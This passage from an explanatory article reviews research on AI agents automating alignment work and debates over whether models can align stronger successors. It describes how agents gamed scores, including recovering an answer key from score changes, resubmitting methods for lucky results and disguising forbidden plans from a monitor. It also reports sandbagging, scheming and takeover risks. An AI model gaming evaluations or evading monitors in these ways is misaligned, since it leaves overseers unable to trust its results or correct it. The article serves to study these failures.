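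Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method combines the teacher's labels with the untrained strong model's own preferences. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of several top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. In the production test, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences badly, and they tried only one idea, so the failure is weak evidence that such methods cannot work at scale. It is still a warning that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

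### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Agents also worked out which model had written each program, and which models' programs were more often correct.
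- Some tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server.

The last trick was to work out correct answers from changes in the score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the weak score is 60% and the ceiling is 90%. Correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by about 0.003. An agent can therefore change one answer, resubmit, and tell whether the new answer is right by whether the PGR rises or falls. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. The server accepted unlimited submissions, so they could have recovered the whole answer key with about a thousand submissions.

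Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected, but keeping the luckiest of many runs is hard to distinguish from ordinary experimentation, and it probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat. The results on mathematics and code are more trustworthy because the agents had not developed their methods on those datasets.

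### Safety training for ten failures

The August study gave agents a problem closer to a developer's daily work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training that would reduce ten known kinds of misconduct in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research and wrote a short paper describing each method before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method was trained for about 30 minutes on one processor.

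Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement, or headroom, that the training had achieved:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the training has closed 0.3 of the 0.6 headroom, or half. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling at another. For three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product. If a method closes 50%, 80% and 10% of the headroom, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 34%. If the weakest result fell to zero, the overall score would also be zero.

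*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the same paper, gives the score for each failure and names the larger model on which the researchers repeated the training.

| Failure | Model trained | Headroom closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B |
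| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B |

Prompt injection means obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page the model reads. Jailbreaks are disguised requests meant to get past a model's refusals.

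The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers have already characterized well. The abstract also now includes "largely" in its claim that the methods preserve general ability. Both changes make the claims more accurate. Scores for following exact instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

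### Did the fixes hold up elsewhere?

For each failure, the researchers kept secret from the agents one benchmark that tested for the same failure in a different setting. The secret benchmark for prompt injection, for example, used an agent with tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then repeated the selected training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. This result is encouraging, but the largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, which is much smaller than frontier models.

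They also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misconduct and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, training lowered the prompt-injection rating from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The deception rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the headroom on the deception benchmarks. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well on the deception audit as the winner. Much of the agents' later progress on deception may therefore have been limited to the benchmarks.

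Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its method closed 71% of the headroom there. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the same method closed 2% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

Chen and colleagues also had to stop agents from making models safer by making them less useful. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten failures. Another scored more than twice as high, at 48.0, but they rejected it because it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 had this fault.

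A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their intentions, so it might catch less cheating if future models write down less of their reasoning.

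### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers implemented the ideas and trained a model with each one three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

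Unlike the people, the agents could see a result and try again, which is how most research is done. Their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and the highest of many scores reflects luck as well as quality. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average over several runs and the human ideas 20%, but these figures compare the agents' best ideas with the people's typical ones. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

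Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine what the agents find. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. People may not need to suggest where to start, since thirty runs that began from a human idea did no better than thirty that did not.

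The agents were not especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. Their advantage was being able to test many variations of a known approach against a reliable score.

One experiment came closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The 65% figure probably overstates the method's effectiveness, because it is the best of many attempts to improve the score on that same audit. The early version had also already learned from some alignment data, and nobody tested whether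 the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, this is much better evidence of practical use than April's half-point result on Sonnet 4.

### Must alignment methods lag behind?

The argument that base models improve faster than post-training rested on the assumption that methods for directing models improve slowly, because they depend on human judgement and on failures that developers have already seen. The two studies contradict part of that assumption. Once people have identified a failure and built good tests for it, agents can search for a remedy in days, so alignment methods do not have to improve at the speed of human experimentation.

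Agents that search for remedies still depend on the failures being known. Suppose developers need six months to deal with the failures of each new model: four to discover them and decide what the model should have done, and two to find a remedy. If agents find the remedy in two days, the total falls only to about four months. To shorten it much further, agents would have to help find failures and build tests.

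Speed also depends on how long each test takes. Five agents could try 150 methods in 48 hours because each one trained for only half an hour. If a failure appeared only after three days of unattended work, the same 150 tests would take 90 days, even with perfect scheduling. Chen and colleagues expect long tests to slow alignment research more than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. The studies show that alignment research need not lag on some failures, but they do not compare its pace with that of capability research, which agents are also speeding up.

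### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Anthropic concludes from the April study that if agents can generate and test ideas with few resources, designing the tests becomes the bottleneck. It also suggests that running many such experiments may make up for agents' poorer sense of which ideas are promising. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) cites a similar view from the researcher Jerry Tworek that the bottleneck moves from producing research to verifying it.

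Agents can also build tests, though not yet very good ones. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to create benchmarks that would challenge AI researchers. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the one it built alone. With one sentence of human direction, the agent built a test of whether scientists' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms, and Opus 5 scored 83%. Detailed instructions and human-chosen sources lowered the score to 66%. The same added help made less difference on a benchmark about spotting dead-end research ideas, lowering the score from 91% to 84%. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the agent worked alone in only one run, so these numbers are rough.

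A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a broken or impossible task also produces one. Li and colleagues therefore had AI judges inspect the tasks. In one case, the judges found that files given to the test-taker revealed the answers. The judges ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmarks, so they may miss some of the same flaws.

The problem is worse when the score is a matter of opinion. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research group Arcadia Impact asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and had AI judges rate each draft. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75, so they kept resubmitting it in the hope of a higher rating. They went back to doing this even after the researchers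 told them to try something new. The setup may have encouraged this, because the researchers had originally told the agents to maximize the score and had fixed the post's conclusion in advance.

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, which made the score useless, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. In another run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone smoothly, but missed that one agent had spent part of its time exploiting noise in the score. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, in language that became steadily harder to follow.

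### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that automation is most dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. They worry about the final product of the research, an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Even if the agents doing the research are not plotting against anyone, that estimate could look convincing and be badly wrong, and a company might then release a dangerous model.

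Human researchers make undetected errors too, but the paper gives several reasons why agents' errors would be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

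Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming. Agents then run ten tests, each of which an aligned model would always pass and a scheming model would pass half the time. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.02%. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability is then 2.5%, about a hundred times higher. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share such assumptions, and people may not notice that they do.

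In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after further experiments and the development of relativity theory. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance if their mistake leads a company to release a model that does irreversible harm.

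This risk is real, but the paper does not measure it. Much of its evidence about current models concerns errors that people did catch. For example, it cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Wen and colleagues also found the agents' methods understandable, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have taken. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. The run in which Arcadia Impact's researcher missed the gaming is a small example of what Bowkis and colleagues fear, although it did no damage.

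The August study largely avoids the problem because it used benchmarks to judge which methods worked. People still chose the benchmarks, and someone would have to decide whether a lower deception score made a particular model safe to release. If agents made that decision, the argument would fully apply.

### Could weak supervision train better judges?

Anthropic offers a partial reply, which is one reason the April study focused on weak-to-strong training. If agents found methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents for fuzzy tasks. For example, people might make many mistakes when rating a thousand research proposals, but a model trained on their ratings might still judge research better than they do.

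Bowkis and colleagues would ask how anyone could tell whether this had worked. The agents reached 0.97 by comparing thousands of predictions with known answers, but a fuzzy task has no such answers, so developers would have to pick a method that had succeeded on other tasks and trust it to work on this one. The April results give limited grounds for that trust, since the same method scored 0.94 in one new subject and 0.47 in another. Raters' mistakes about research are also likely to be systematic, which makes them easier for a strong model to learn.

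Scalable oversight could provide a check by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are sufficient. Some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is to a new model. Debate also combines its parts as steps in a logical argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results that may all be wrong together.

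Researchers can test the reply on problems whose answers are known but hidden from the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends. One could train the model on non-experts' ratings of the original proposals, then check whether it predicts which projects succeeded. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of this work, testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate them. A good result would make the reply much more credible for ordinary research. People would still have to judge whether success at predicting past projects carries over to assessing a model more capable than any yet built.

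## Can each model align a stronger successor?

People may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. If they can align one model well enough to trust it, that model could help them align a slightly stronger one, which could then do the same for the next. The argument works like a mathematical induction and has four premises:

1. Some model, at about today's level or a little above it, is aligned well enough to trust.
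2. That model can supervise or help train a slightly stronger one, so that the new model is just as trustworthy.
3. Each new model can repeat the step.
4. Errors do not build up along the way.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends the argument in a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post's author thinks an AI takeover is plausible but sees no good reason to call it more than 98% likely.

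The post gives two versions of the argument. In the more demanding one, developers build AI researchers as trustworthy as the best people alive, run perhaps 10,000 of them at ten times human speed, and have them work on alignment. These researchers would have to stay trustworthy even if they had the power to take over the world, a test the author thinks most people would fail.

The other version requires less. Developers train a model on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months and check that it follows instructions on them. They then ask it to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month tasks. If each successor doubled the length again, the seventh would handle tasks that take an expert 128 years. The author hopes that each generation would also follow instructions in more kinds of situations than the last, so that a partly aligned model could start a process that produces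 a fully aligned one.

### Is there a model to start from?

Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, assessed current models favorably in November 2025. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a median human would, he would probably pick Claude, though he thought the choice was close. But he thought developers had faced only the easy version of the alignment problem, because people could still check a model's work by reading it, and the misaligned models developers had found did little to hide their misalignment.

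In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources:

- Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model. He put this at 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model learned in pretraining (10–15%).
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own (20–25%).

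Hubinger still worries most about long tasks. Training a model to run a business for profit, for example, rewards it for gaining money and influence. An agent with long-term goals also has a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't change those goals. If it does so, the rewards no longer correct its goals, which can then drift in any direction. This is a problem for the induction argument because a model that can carry out a year of research may need this kind of training. Hubinger's percentages are personal estimates, and he wrote that developers had not yet done enough of this training to test the idea.

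The incidents of 2026 give another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in a post that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Nobody should let such a model train its successor. Other models may be more trustworthy, but a commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* warns against mistaking systems that are not yet dangerous for systems that are aligned.

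The same discussion includes a dispute about how serious current models' faults are. A researcher who had tested models for scheming reported that some deliberately underperformed, even when nobody had given them a goal and the tests had ruled out confusion. The post's author replied that this was rare, and that models that rarely scheme usually report one another. If that is right, a group of imperfect models might be a good enough starting point even though no single model is.

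### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first premise for any model that would be useful. They write that an AI able to solve superalignment would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", in a passage from the book that *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes. They think a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and would say so if it were honest. Solving it would take an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses, which they think people cannot safely build or trust until they have already solved alignment.

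The post argues that no model in the chain has to solve the whole problem, since the first one only has to align a model slightly stronger than itself. Thousands of copies working together might surpass any genius, but each copy would still do research much like what it was trained on. The author sees no reason why 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

Another commenter doubts that such a researcher would face only familiar situations. A year of valuable research requires general problem-solving, and a model capable of that can also reason about why it is doing the research and what it would do with more power. On this view, the dangerous shift to unfamiliar situations happens at about human level, when the chain of models aligning their successors has barely begun.

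The experiments with automated researchers partly support the post. Agents far short of genius have already found useful training methods, but the problems they worked on had a numerical score. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is about the parts of alignment that have no score, and nobody knows how much intelligence those parts require.

### How small is a small step?

The second premise seems very hard to satisfy, since the supervisor has to judge work it cannot do. The post suggests two ways around this. Several 12-month models could split the grading of one 24-month model. Or a 12-month model could collect difficult forecasting questions from historical records, hide the outcomes from the stronger model, and use them to grade forecasts it could not have made itself.

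Grading against known outcomes works well for forecasts, but the supervisor could not use it to judge whether a change to a model's training makes that model more honest. The supervisor would instead have to rely on divided grading, or on the stronger model learning more than the supervisor's labels contain.

The post argues that the step can be repeated because supervisors become more capable as the work gets harder. People would be very bad at checking a superintelligence's engineering, but a slightly weaker superintelligence would do the checking, so no generation would have a supervisor far below its own level.

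One commenter in the discussion accepts that the gap in ability might stay small but argues that the problem would change. A developer who had trained a model not to invent facts would have a better supervisor, but not one that was much better at training away flattery. The commenter compares alignment to computer security, where engineers keep fixing holes while new features open others, so the number of holes does not fall steadily to zero.

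Hubinger gives a more specific reason why a small gain in capability could cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model can play either an AI from fiction or its best guess at a real superintelligence, and either character can be aligned or misaligned. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training favours the fictional characters, whose misconduct tends to be obvious, such as blackmail. A stronger model plays the superintelligence well, so training may begin to favour that character instead. If that character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding it.

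The gaps in ability between successive models may also be large. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professional to never losing to the strongest. If general ability rose that fast, a chain could pass from models that people can check to models far beyond them in one or two generations. Developers could make the steps smaller by stopping a training run partway and handing over to the unfinished model, but each stop takes time, and a company racing its competitors has little of it.

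### Ten handovers

Suppose that each handover keeps alignment intact with a probability of 0.95 and that failures are independent. The probability that ten handovers all succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A commenter on the post suggested 98% per step, which gives 82% after ten steps. A 90% chance over ten steps would require about 99% per step. All these figures apply only if the first model was aligned. If there is only an 80% chance of that, the 60% falls to 48%.

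The post's author would object that this leaves out correction. Errors could be caught before a new model takes over, or repaired afterwards:

| Assumption, with a 5% failure rate per handover | Chance that the tenth successor is aligned |
|---|---|
| No correction | 60% |
| Checks catch 80% of failures before the new model takes over | 90% |
| Each handover has a 10% chance of repairing an earlier failure | 73% |
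| Each handover has a 50% chance of repairing an earlier failure | 91% |

With repair, the chance that the latest model is aligned eventually stops falling as the chain grows, and at a 50% repair rate it settles at about 91%. But the chance that at least one of the ten successors is misaligned is 40%, the same as without repair. Catching errors before a model takes charge is therefore much safer than repairing them afterwards, which is enough only if a misaligned model cannot do irreversible harm or sabotage the repair while it is in charge.

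*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests that developers create a varied population of AI researchers, which would probably go wrong in slightly different ways, and have them find and fix one another's faults. Besides ordinary tests, developers could use lie detectors that read a model's internal state. The author admits that this might not work, but thinks developers could detect a model that planned to behave well on six-month tasks and defect once it was building the next successor, or at least that this would be easier than preparing a model for a completely unfamiliar situation.

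Varied checkers are more useful because checkers with the same blind spot miss the same problems, as could happen with the ten tests for scheming that all rested on one assumption. Disagreement between checkers is less informative about values than about facts, because two AIs can disagree on a moral question without either being badly aligned.

A shared flaw does not make the basic calculation worse. If every failure came from one fault in the common training method, and there was a 5% chance that the fault existed, all ten handovers would succeed 95% of the time. A shared flaw is dangerous because it can defeat every check at once and may have no visible effect until models pass a certain level. A long run of successful handovers would then create false confidence.

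Alignment is also a matter of degree. Suppose the first model misbehaves in 2% of situations. If each successor misbehaves a fifth less often than the model before it, the rate falls to 0.2% after ten handovers, but if each misbehaves a fifth more often, the rate rises to 12%. The steps are the same size in both cases, so small gaps between models don't determine whether alignment improves or decays along the chain.

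### Where Yudkowsky and Irving part

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, was chief scientist at AISI and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns to state beliefs, raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky first said he expects superalignment to be too hard for today's human institutions or any that closely resemble them. Irving raised his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, before a longer discussion of scalable oversight.

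Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to combine training models to have good character, having them help supervise themselves, and monitoring them closely. He said this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He also thought the right time to slow AI development had already passed.

Irving's main worry is a "phase shift" at about human level. People can correct a model's mistakes below that level, but above it models increasingly determine the feedback that trains the next models. None of today's evidence comes from models above that level. He imagines a perfectly aligned superintelligence sent back in time to supervise its own training, which would probably go well even with today's methods. Developers have to start with imperfect supervisors instead.

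Irving gave two examples of what imperfect supervision can do. A Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. At DeepMind in about 2022, a model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions wrote horribly racist poems once the team had taught it poetry. The Go example applies directly to the induction, because a supervisor that stays the same throughout a training run is like an opponent of fixed strength. Replacing the supervisor between generations helps only if the new model has not already learned to exploit the old one. The poetry example is weaker evidence, since the model was far less capable than today's. Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

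Irving leaves open the possibility that drift improves a model's behaviour. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it crosses the human level, it may steer its own training signal towards better behaviour and settle there. A model that starts further away may hack its rewards more with each round and settle into bad behaviour instead. With some training methods, enough training may always end badly, however close the model starts. Irving thinks research could improve the odds by finding out which methods can lead a model to settle into good behaviour and how close it must start.

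Yudkowsky considers the bad outcome close to certain. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. He and Irving both think that nobody has shown current plans to be adequate. But Irving thinks the outcome is uncertain and that better research could change it, whereas Yudkowsky thinks existing institutions will fail.

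In the discussion of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a defender of Yudkowsky uses an analogy to show how someone could be so confident about a question that looks open. The last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139, might seem to be anything until one notices that 10 is one of the factors, so the digit must be 0. The post's author replied that none of the arguments for doom is that simple. The reply is fair, since the steps in the argument about AI, unlike those in a proof about factorials, depend on how training works in practice.

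### Finding the method along the way

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects a less orderly process. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the introduction to a November podcast interview, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But in Patel's summary, no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the rapid progress leading to it.

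Developers could still have better than even odds overall if they had several approaches. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. If all three failed for the same reason, the chance would stay at 40%. Developers would also need to be able to tell which method had worked.

In the interview, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks it quite likely that people would lose control of the systems at some point during a rapid rise in their capabilities. He says the risk of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers continue without precautions that slow them down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

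If ten handovers had to fit into one year, each would have about five weeks for training, testing and repair. A model could not finish a project lasting several months before its replacement arrived. Running many copies faster would help with research that consists of thinking or short experiments, but it would not help find faults that take months to appear.

Hubinger supports using AI to research the hard parts of alignment, but gives several reasons why people must work on those parts too. Automation will probably be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Aligning the AI that does the research may require solving some of those problems. People who have never worked on a problem will also struggle to tell the AI what to do or judge its work. And if companies are racing, the AI may not have enough time to finish.

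### When to hand over

Handing alignment over to AI can be the safer choice even when nobody is sure that the AI is trustworthy, because human oversight can fail too. Suppose people supervising the next model themselves would fail 30% of the time, a trustworthy AI would fail 10% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would always fail. If there is a 90% chance that the AI is trustworthy, handing over alignment fails 19% of the time, which is better than human supervision. If the chance is 70%, it fails 37% of the time, which is worse. The two options are equally risky when the chance is about 78%.

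Developers therefore need evidence that the AI is better at the work than the people it would replace, and separate evidence that it is trustworthy. Competence is easier to establish, because staff could use the model for several months, try to make it fail, and compare its decisions with their own. Such a trial is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy model with the goal of getting the job would also behave well. The calculation also assumes that developers must build the next model now. If they could wait while people improved their own methods, they should require a higher probability that the AI is trustworthy.

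Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* looks at full deference, in which AIs do almost all the work of building aligned successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. It recommends deferring only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy. A stronger AI might do the work better, but it would be harder to test and more dangerous if the tests were wrong. Developers could also defer fully on some tasks while keeping safeguards on others, which Redwood Research expects to matter well before full deference.

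Containment could also make the first premise less demanding. Hubinger suggests making sabotage so difficult that people can get useful alignment research even from a fairly misaligned model, at least within some range of abilities. Before containment failed, developers would have to produce a model they could trust.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Developers can test some of the disputed premises on models that exist or soon will. They can check whether a model that follows instructions on one set of month-long research projects also does so on another, and later repeat the test with year-long projects. They can measure how often different models miss the same fault. They can also plant a known fault in the first of a chain of small models, have each model train the next, and see whether the fault fades or spreads. Hubinger favours experiments with deliberately misaligned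 models because the researchers know what a good method should find.

Such a chain could show whether errors shrink or grow among models weaker than people, but not whether the same pattern holds above human level, where Irving expects the shift. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories: that each handover has a 99% chance of succeeding, or that this holds only until models surpass people, after which handovers fail. Five successful handovers below human level are equally likely under both theories, so the odds remain even. Five failures would be far more informative, because they would be very unlikely under either theory.

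Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil over how well the apparent niceness of current AIs predicts the behavior of future AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people. More observations of current models would improve the estimate of how nice they are, but would not establish how well that estimate applies to future ones.

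Irving thinks researchers can get some evidence in advance. They can design small experiments around an obstacle they expect above human level, much as OpenAI used small models to stand in for human supervisors. They can also write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and try to prove whether an oversight method would work on it. He says no current method passes this test, even in a simplified setting. A proof would only be as good as its assumptions, but if researchers proved that a method fails, developers could avoid relying on it before they built the system it was meant to control. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that only an AI beyond humanity's geniuses could solve alignment is harder to test this way. A weaker AI could refute it by finding a solution, but people would have to recognize the solution was right.
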